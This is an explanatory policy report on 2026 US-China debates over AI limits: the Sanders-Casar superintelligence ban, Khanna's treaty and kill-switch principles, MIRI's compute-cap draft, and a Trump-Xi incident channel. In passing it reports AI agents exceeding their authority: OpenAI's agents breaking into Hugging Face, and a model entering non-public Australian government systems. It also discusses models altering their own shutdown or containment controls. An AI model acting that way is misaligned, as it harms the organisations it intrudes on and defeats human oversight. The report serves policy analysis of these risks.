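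A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban. Its staff would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could force companies that broke it to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

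The pause could last a long time. Federal agencies often take more than a year to write a major rule, and this department would first have to hire its staff. The one-page summary gives no deadline and no threshold for what counts as "advanced" AI, whether in computing power or anything else.

The bill asks for less from China than Sanders does. Under the bill, U.S. policy would be to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence. But according to the sponsors' summary, the domestic ban and pause do not depend on a foreign agreement, so American developers would have to stop even if China refused to negotiate. That could persuade Beijing that Washington was serious, or it could remove China's reason to offer anything in return. Amodei, who favours slowing down in some ways, told CBS News that the "toughest aspect"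 of the companies' situation was that China might not honour a slowdown.

Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their worry is worth taking seriously because they know the industry, but a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

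Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won Congress. The party has since won both chambers, but Trump remains the obstacle. He told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but he has also dismissed calls to pause advanced development.

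### Khanna's five principles

Khanna's plan for a treaty with China has five principles: a global pause on recursive self-improvement, a global pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), mandatory kill switches, mandatory auditing, and verification. Many researchers use "AGI" to mean AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work, but Khanna defines it as "AI that exceeds human capabilities", so his pause would cover much the same systems as Sanders's ban. The kill switches would let developers disable a system if people lost control of it.

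A kill switch is easiest to require for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. It would do little to stop an open-weight model, because the developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. A treaty that required effective kill switches might therefore have to bar developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models.

Khanna sometimes calls for a ban and sometimes for a pause, and his planned Human Control Over AI Act could combine the two. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on recursively self-improving models that would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls.

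The bill would put independent auditors who report directly to the agency inside every frontier laboratory. The agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, so the rules would cover prototypes that a company never meant to sell. Employees who disabled safeguards, logs or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Deploying a model that destroyed civilian populations would become a crime against humanity.

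Khanna based the plan on conversations with AI safety groups, not on requests from AI executives. The groups included METR, Palisade Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. On China, the bill asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements and targeted export controls.

### The letters and the working group

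Khanna asked the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American laboratories in slowing development until safeguards caught up. None had replied by his deadline of 22 September.

A week later he wrote again, to the three chief executives, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Eddie Wu of Alibaba and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. Prokerala's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether they were developing self-improving systems, when they expected to build AGI or superintelligence, and whether they had kill switches. He also asked whether they tested models on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks, and whether they would accept independent inspections and help develop ways to verify a future agreement.

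A member of Congress cannot force a Chinese company to answer. Khanna accepted that full replies were unlikely and said he wanted to shame the companies and start a debate among them about safety, according to Financiarul, a Romanian outlet relaying his interview with The Verge. The second letters may have made a reply even less likely, because they also accused the companies of taking part in human rights abuses, supporting China's military and illicitly distilling American models.

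His letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more practical. He asked for assessments of how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, and of how Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic risks. He also urged the intelligence agencies to get better at monitoring Chinese frontier laboratories. All of this would be useful even without a treaty. The government needs a plan for responding to a loss of control, no matter who built the system. If there were negotiations, an American negotiator would want to know what Chinese leaders fear before proposing limits.

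Khanna regards a working group of American and Chinese technologists as the first step towards a treaty. The group would recommend common safeguards and develop ways to check that both sides were following them. IANS reported that on NBC's *Meet the Press* he also called for monitoring of frontier laboratories and argued that China would have its own reasons to agree, because self-improving AI is a bigger risk to a closed society. He wants scientists and engineers to lead the debate because he thinks executives care too much about profit and politicians do not understand the technology. The experts could settle how to measure an ability or record a training run, but not how much military or economic advantage each country should give up, which is a political choice.

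### The shadow hearings

Khanna presented these ideas at two shadow hearings, which members of the minority party organise themselves. The members can question witnesses in public, but they cannot compel attendance or send a bill to the House floor.

Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP held the first hearing on 23 September, shortly before the Trump-Xi summit. It addressed the need for a binding, enforceable and verifiable agreement about catastrophic AI risks, and a later release called it the first congressional hearing of its kind (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). That day, all eleven Democrats on the committee also urged Trump to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi. Khanna has since said that he set out his five principles at the first hearing.

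Three experts testified at the second hearing in early December: Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI; Ben Angel Chang, the founding chief executive of the Center for American Continuity; and Janet Egan, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress. The Democrats planned to ask them about automated cyberattacks, weaknesses in frontier models, Chinese progress and AGI. MIRI had already drafted a detailed international agreement to stop superintelligence.

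By then Khanna had given up on a comprehensive treaty in the near future because Trump was in the White House, but he thought waiting two years for another president would be too dangerous. EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that he named three areas where the two countries could act quickly.

Khanna began with cyberattacks, saying that American models generally have better safeguards than China's freely downloadable ones. He called on Xi to stop Chinese companies from automating attacks and argued that a collapse of critical infrastructure would hurt China as much as the United States.

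On biology, he wanted both countries to restrict access to advanced models that could help someone design a biological weapon. Each government would impose the rule on its own companies. This is probably the easiest of the three proposals to agree on, because approved researchers could keep using the models to look for new drugs and neither country would have to stop developing the models.

The remaining area was AGI, which Khanna wants to prevent either country from building. He warned that it could exist by the end of the next Congress, in January 2029. This would be much harder to do quickly than the other two, because it is one of the most demanding parts of the treaty he had just said was out of reach, and it needs the same definitions and checks.

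Khanna also said that losing the AI race would be an economic and national security nightmare. He wants the United States to stay ahead of China while both countries stop short of AGI. These aims are compatible if the treaty lets the countries compete below that limit, as he intends, but they are harder to reconcile if the leading country believes that one more advance would make its lead permanent.

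### Where AI-assisted research ends and self-improvement begins

A treaty against recursive self-improvement has to distinguish it from the ordinary use of AI in research. Khanna told NBC that by this he meant AI that people no longer train and that "can train itself", and that nobody could build it yet. His definition is easy to understand but too broad. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became extremely good at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It trained itself in an ordinary sense, but it was no threat to anyone.

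Casar has a better definition of recursive self-improvement, which he describes as the process by which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. This definition covers what the AI produces as well as how it learns. If "more advanced" meant more capable in general, it would exclude a program that only got better at Go. Its weakness is the phrase "without human input", because a company can keep a person involved without giving that person much to do.

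Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory tells its AI agents to make the next model better at scientific research. In one week the agents propose 1,000 changes to the training code, test them on small models and recommend the best combination. The researcher reviews the changes in an eight-hour day, spending about 29 seconds on each, and approves the full training run. The model had human input in building its successor, because the researcher set the goal and could have refused to approve the run. But the AI did nearly all the work, and no one could properly judge 1,000 technical changes at that speed.

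The example is invented but close to current practice. Kokotajlo says that AIs write almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with people acting like managers. A ban on any AI contribution to AI research would stop much of these companies' current work, but a company could get around a ban on fully automated research by keeping one employee nominally involved.

The bill's supporters do not seem to agree on where it draws this line. Casar says it would immediately halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", which suggests that companies would have to stop something they already do. Khanna also supports the bill but says the self-improving technology it targets does not exist yet. If he is right, the ban would cost American companies little today, but it would cost them a great deal if Casar's wording covers agents that write training code.

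Negotiators could try to define how much human work is enough. Counting hours or approvals would be simple, but a company could meet the quota with superficial reviews. The treaty could instead require a named researcher to explain every important change to the training process without help from the model, because people who understand the changes are better able to notice a dangerous one. This rule would be harder to enforce, since experts can disagree about which changes are important and whether an explanation is good enough.

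Khanna's planned bill avoids some of the difficulty of defining AI self-improvement by requiring companies to get a federal agency's approval for it. The agency could permit an AI that corrects software errors and refuse one that redesigns the training process. This could work within one country, because a company would have to accept the agency's decision or challenge it in court. Under a treaty, however, two governments would interpret the same words, and each would be tempted to classify its own laboratories' work as ordinary research and its rival's as self-improvement.

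The bill's ban on models that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls is clearer, because an investigator can often establish whether an agent altered a control and whether a person had authorised it. The ban also addresses something close to what happened in the Hugging Face incident. But it would not stop a model from designing a much more capable successor while leaving every existing control in place. A treaty would probably need both rules, and the one on controls would probably be easier to agree on first.

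### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement that relies less on judging whether a person is still in charge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. The limits would last until AI development could proceed without risks such as human extinction, war and catastrophic misuse. People could keep using current, beneficial AI applications.

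MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs larger than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or twenty times that limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The draft is therefore much stricter than the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar, which would hold advanced development at today's level.

A limit on computation has a practical advantage over a ban on superintelligence because a company can calculate the size of a training run before it starts. Neither the company nor a regulator has to build and test the model to find out whether it is illegal. The limit also applies equally whether people or AI agents designed the run. However, it would stop harmless large models as well as dangerous ones.

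It would also become weaker as training methods improved. If *C* is the limit and researchers make training *g* times more efficient each year, a run at the limit after *t* years achieves as much as a run of this size would have achieved at the start:

*E* = *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If training efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would after three years be equivalent to one of 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the original efficiency. That is more than the estimated training compute for GPT-4, so a developer could build a comparable model without exceeding the limit. To prevent this, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the discovery of better methods.

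MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computation, but it is hard to decide which research to forbid. An engineer who makes a chatbot cheaper to run may discover a technique that also makes training more efficient. Allowing that work would gradually weaken the limit on computation, but forbidding it would require governments to police research that companies do for ordinary commercial reasons, whether people or AI agents carry it out.

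## The case for talks without binding limits

The Trump administration wants to talk to China about AI, but it will not accept a rule that could slow American companies. It is willing to exchange warnings about serious incidents, compare methods of testing models and declare that people must stay in command of weapons. By early December 2026, this approach had produced a dialogue, a plan for a channel to communicate about incidents and a verbal understanding about military AI.

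### The administration's reasoning

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the talks, described the policy on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also expected them to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that Americans should have no illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

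The policy depends on the American lead in AI. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because it was ahead, and that he doubted the talks would happen if China were ahead by as much (Awesome Capital, *AI talks with China possible because of US lead*, 2026). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he planned to establish American best practices and then "roll those out to the world". If he is right about why China is talking, a treaty that slowed American laboratories would also weaken Washington in later negotiations.

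A limit would also affect the leading country first. Suppose China is a year behind when a treaty caps AI at the level of the best American models. American companies would have to stop improving their models at once, while Chinese companies could continue for another year. An incident channel doesn't put the leading country at this disadvantage, and either government can benefit from a warning without much trust in the other.

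Bessent also thinks America's lead in AI protects the country. He said in November that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that America's best protection was for its laboratories to stay "at the frontier", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). A laboratory with a better model can find a software flaw and help repair it before an attacker with a weaker model discovers it. In May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch such flaws, and it planned to do the same with smaller banks. A pause in development would also delay this kind of defence.

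But Bessent was wrong about where the attacks come from. OpenAI's agents, not a Chinese model, broke into Hugging Face. An American lead also protects only the defenders who are allowed to use American models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that closed American models were no help in defending the company because their safeguards blocked his staff. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they used an open Chinese model instead.

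Trump's objection is mostly about cost and sovereignty. He told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to be careful with its "bad elements". By "globalist" he seems to mean rules that an international body would impose on the United States. An understanding between two presidents fits this view better, since either can abandon it.

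In September Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can deter a company that fears punishment and imprison someone who uses a model to commit a crime. They would be much less useful against a pandemic or a permanent loss of control, because prosecution comes after the harm and could not undo it.

Another weakness in the administration's position is that Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous but has not asked for any right to examine them. Exchanging test methods could still make those models safer, but Washington would have to rely on Chinese developers choosing to adopt better tests.

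### The Biden talks, 2023 to 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Both governments recorded the decision in their written summaries of the meeting, but they did not set an agenda or promise any limits.

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts had little in common. The Americans said they had discussed safety and raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested U.S. restrictions on their industry. Those different priorities largely explain why the talks stalled, with no second round before Biden left office.

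In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. It was a political commitment with no means of verification, and it required no change from the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already kept a person involved in such decisions. But American officials had earlier that year publicly urged China to make the pledge, so Xi's agreement was a small success.

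### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices, so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". This was a statement of intent from one side, and the protocol has not yet appeared.

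The first dialogue took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week and proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Putting AI in the trade talks gives the dialogue the backing of senior officials, Bessent and He, who already meet regularly. This may make it easier to sustain than the Geneva talks. But they also negotiate over tariffs, and China can easily ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses then, the AI dialogue could collapse too.

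Trump and Xi then described their positions differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. Trump had at least oversimplified the Chinese position, though Xi proposed no specific boundary.

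The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, at the end of the visit. According to the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. China published its own list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day.

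The two accounts match on the main points. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported a dialogue about risks and benefits, another round in November and a channel for incidents. The accounts differ most clearly in terminology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese announcements kept "AI". Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

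The dialogue and the channel, neither of which limits AI, are the best-documented results of the 2026 talks because both governments confirmed them in writing. The channel was still a plan in November, when The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" one.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

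Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. American officials have since made two claims about AI that go beyond the September results.

Trump made the broader claim, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the White House the next day he announced "joint guardrails", saying that superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September, by contrast, he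 had wanted to leave AI as it was.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He saw no conflict between this agreement and the race for AI supremacy, which he said the United States had to keep winning.

The Chinese account confirms neither claim in those terms. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that, in Beijing's version, the leaders pledged greater cooperation on AI. Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions no specific limits on military systems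 (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The White House had not published an account when the first reports appeared, and VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement from the talks.

Bessent's claim is plausible, since Xi had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons and speaks often of human control over AI. But until an official text appears, the military commitment is known only from one government's description of a private conversation. The guardrails are even vaguer, because Trump said the leaders had not defined them.

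Bessent's wording is also too vague to settle important cases. The first half of his sentence covers "any military decisions", but the second covers only "major military actions". If a commander approves an operation and drones then choose 200 targets on their own, a person took part in the decision to launch the operation, but nobody decided on any of the strikes. The reported commitment could be read as forbidding or allowing this.

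Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than an adversary. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. On 30 September, U.S. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly's two bills to preserve human judgment in the U.S. military have not passed.

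### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a separate date two days before the Shenzhen summit. The leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised round. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's wording that way in September, and Bessent said before the summit that it would advance the dialogue. But neither government appears to have reported a session where officials compared tests or agreed on how the channel would operate.

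The next opportunity is the G20 summit in December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. Trump and Xi confirmed in September that they would meet there, CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported. As of early December, neither government had announced an AI agreement for them to sign. The two leaders will also have to deal with chip restrictions and the approaching end of the trade truce.

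Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an important measure of success would be whether the leaders' earlier agreements became working arrangements. For AI, that would mean each side would name an office to run the incident channel, and the two would agree on what to report through it.

### How an incident channel would work

Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own country's models causes a serious incident. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as serious or what should happen after an alert. A working channel would probably need these steps:

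1. A developer discovers that its model has done something dangerous and tells its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident meets the agreed threshold for an alert.
3. A duty officer tells the other government what happened, which systems may be at risk, whether the incident is continuing and whether a person ordered it.
4. The other government confirms receipt within an agreed time and checks its own networks.
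5. It replies with what it has found, asks questions and describes any action it plans to take.
6. The two sides keep exchanging updates until they agree that the incident is over.

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington could not have sent a warning before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A Chinese company that noticed the attack as quickly as Hugging Face did might by then have traced it to American computers and concluded that the U.S. government was behind it.

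A channel used only for warnings would have carried no messages during those four days. It would be more useful if Beijing could also use it to ask whether Washington knew anything about the attack. American officials could reply that they had not ordered the attack and were questioning the laboratories. Even an incomplete answer might persuade Beijing to wait before retaliating.

Developers would also have to report incidents to their governments much faster than some laws require, because a cyberattack could spread through a country's networks in hours. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, with a shorter deadline for imminent threats to life.

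The threshold for an alert is harder to settle. EconoTimes reported that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, a threshold based on deaths or damage would not require an alert, but one based on unauthorised entry into government systems would.

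A low threshold for alerts would give earlier warnings, but it could produce so many that officials stopped treating them as urgent. Each alert would also reveal to a rival something about what a model can do and which defences it got past. A high threshold would protect those secrets, but warnings might come too late. The governments could reduce the problem by sending routine notices for contained incidents and urgent alerts for any that are still spreading or could look like an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

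According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two governments lack shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond. The channel can reduce this danger only if the government receiving a message believes it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could claim that a model had acted on its own. The victim would need the model's logs to check that claim, and nothing in the September announcements provides for sharing them.

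A communication channel also doesn't guarantee that either government will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. An agreed response time would make it more embarrassing to ignore a call, but either government could still do so.

The channel would also not make an incident less likely. It would help most when a model had caused limited damage and the governments might misunderstand each other. If people had permanently lost control of a much more capable system, a warning might help another country disconnect some of its networks, but it would come after the last good chance to stop the system.

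### What the legislators have obtained

Members of Congress have obtained much of the communication they asked for but almost none of the limits. The table shows their main demands as of early December 2026.

| Demand | Status | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trump raises AI with Xi in person (Van Hollen letter) | Met | He did so in Shenzhen, by his own account |
| A standing crisis channel (Meeks-Bera-Jacobs letter, Liccardo-Kiley bill, Cantwell framework) | Partly met | Both governments agreed to create one but have published no operating rules |
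| A sustained, practical dialogue (Meeks-Bera-Jacobs letter) | Partly met | The dialogue exists and has met at least once |
| Common testing standards (both letters, Liccardo-Kiley bill) | Partly met at most | Bessent expected to exchange testing practices; the governments have announced no common standard |
| Human control of autonomous weapons (Van Hollen letter) | Partly met, if Bessent is right | The United States reports a spoken commitment that China's summary does not confirm |
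| Keeping advanced AI from third parties (Meeks-Bera-Jacobs letter) | Not met | Bessent promised a protocol on non-state actors in May; neither government has published one |
| Contact between safety researchers (Meeks-Bera-Jacobs letter, Liccardo-Kiley bill) | Not met | The September announcements set up talks between governments |
| Binding safeguards with verification or inspections (Van Hollen letter, Liccardo-Kiley bill, Khanna) | Refused so far | Trump opposes rules that would "control or stifle" AI |
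| A pause, or a ban on superintelligence or self-improving AI (Sanders, Casar, Khanna) | Refused | Trump rejects a pause and wants to encourage superintelligence |

Common testing standards are the demand most likely to advance. Bessent already wants to compare the tests that developers run before release, and Trump has said he will accept moderate safety rules. Comparing the two countries' tests on open-weight models would not slow any company or give foreigners access to a laboratory.

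## The case against an agreement with China

Opponents of an AI agreement think China would gain more from it than the United States would. They expect Beijing to break its promises and use inspections to steal technology. They also think that the American lead in AI protects the country and that a treaty would shrink that lead. Some distrust even the limited talks that the Trump administration has begun, while others would accept talks but oppose limits on AI.

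### Doubts about Beijing

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, doubts that the Chinese government would honor a treaty, according to Virasoro Virtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China*, an Argentine summary of reporting by The Verge. "China is deliberately trying to steal AI models, because it is behind us," he said in April, in the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*. If he is right, China would have a reason to sign a treaty, let it slow American companies and keep working in secret.

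The Los Angeles Times reported in September that top Trump officials questioned whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement, and that the president's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all. Enforcement would be a problem even if verification worked. Inspectors might find a secret training run, but no court could order Beijing to stop it. Washington would have to respond with tariffs, chip restrictions or a return to unrestricted development, and it already uses tariffs and chip restrictions for other purposes.

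Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, accepts that the Communist Party would not want an uncontrollable AI. But he told the Los Angeles Times it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing therefore wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it thinks it is behind. Chan (2026) supports Remler's doubt in *China is scared of AI*, which says Chinese companies believe runaway self-improvement is a long way off and are trying to move faster to close the gap. Chan has also said, however, that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind.

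Supporters reply that a treaty does not need trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, accepts the opponents' main condition that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too, so she mostly disagrees with them about whether inspectors could provide that confidence.

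### Divisions within both parties

After Trump's trip to Beijing in May, Semafor asked three senators about the administration's plan for talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the most sceptical. "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner," he said, and he thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks about the parameters for AI "just so there is some kind of international agreement". He expected AI to threaten both Chinese and American culture. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, was not opposed but wanted more details.

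The senators were discussing a dialogue, not inspections, so Lankford's answer doesn't show that he would let Chinese inspectors into an American laboratory. But Blumenthal's objection would apply even more strongly to inspections.

The parties disagree much less about whether the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that keeping the lead had support from both parties at a congressional hearing in June. Khanna, who wants a treaty, also wants the United States to stay ahead.

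### How a pause could erase the American lead

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed AI regulations into law, the United States "will lose the race to China," according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots." Both remarks imply that a dangerous technology is worse in a rival's hands, though neither man was discussing a treaty.

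Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a Politico forum that "you cannot do safety from second place." She was concerned that American safety efforts would be futile if China won the AI race. Anthropic would benefit commercially from policies that hold back Chinese competitors, but the argument does not depend on the company's motives. American safety rules would do little about the world's most dangerous model if a Chinese company had built it.

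A cap on capability binds the leader first, whereas a pause should preserve the lead, but only if both countries really stop.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and the two countries agree to pause for a year. American companies stop completely. China half observes the pause, either by working at half speed all year or by stopping for six months and working normally for the other six. In both cases China makes six months of progress and draws level. If *G* is the lead at the start, *T* is the length of the pause, *h* is the share of the pause that China observes and *r* is the speed of its secret work relative to normal, the lead afterwards is

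*G*<sub>after</sub> = *G* − *r* × (1 − *h*) × *T*

With *r* = 1, this gives 6 − (0.5 × 12) = 0 months. The calculation measures progress in months of work at the normal pace. It assumes that this pace is the same in both countries, that nobody detects the cheating, and that China steals nothing during the pause.

| What China does during a one-year pause | Speed of its secret work | Result |
|---|---|---|
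| Stops completely | None | The United States leads by 6 months |
| Observes half the pause | Half the normal speed | The United States leads by 3 months |
| Observes half the pause | Normal speed | The countries are level |
| Ignores the pause | Normal speed | China leads by 6 months |

The assumption that secret work would go at normal speed is doubtful. A hidden project might have to avoid renting computers abroad and limit how many people knew about it. It would also have no new American models to copy. If these obstacles halved its speed, the United States would keep half its lead.

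Supporters could also propose a shorter pause. Even with secret work at normal speed, a half-observed pause of three months would reduce the lead only from 6 months to 4.5. The United States could then look for evidence of cheating before agreeing to another three months. The strength of this reply depends on whether the United States can detect cheating that quickly or would need as long as a year.

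The lead is also useful for slowing down, because a country six months ahead can stop for up to six months without being overtaken, even if its rival never pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up, but also that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. In passages quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, slowing down might be worth losing a few months of the lead.

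The argument about losing the U.S. lead is much weaker against shared safety tests than against a pause. A test before release delays sales, but the developer can keep working on its next model while it waits.

### The country that obeys its own law

Opponents also worry that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. An American company that broke a ban could be prosecuted, or exposed by journalists or its own employees. Beijing has the power to stop its companies, but it could also quietly exempt one of them and gain an advantage while American companies obeyed the ban. A Chinese employee who exposed the exemption could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

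A serious objection to the Sanders-Casar bill is that it would bind American developers even if China refused to negotiate. A treaty could avoid the problem by starting both countries' obligations on the same day and suspending them if either side broke the rules. The United States would still need proof of a violation before it could justify resuming work, and China could keep gaining ground while American officials argued about the evidence.

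### What inspectors could learn

Blumenthal's warning about theft is strongest when an inspector needs to see the thing that a spy would most like to steal. Different kinds of access carry different risks:

| Access | Why an inspector might want it | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | To measure dangerous abilities | Material for training a copy, and ways around safeguards |
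| Training code and records | To see how a company built a model and how much computing it used | Methods that make training cheaper or more effective |
| A data centre | To count chips and see how the company uses them | The design of the network and weaknesses in its security |
| Model weights | To confirm that the tested model is the one in use | The complete model |

Theft of a model's weights would be the worst case, because the thief could run the model without paying to train it. A stolen training method could also be valuable for years, since a company can use it on many later models.

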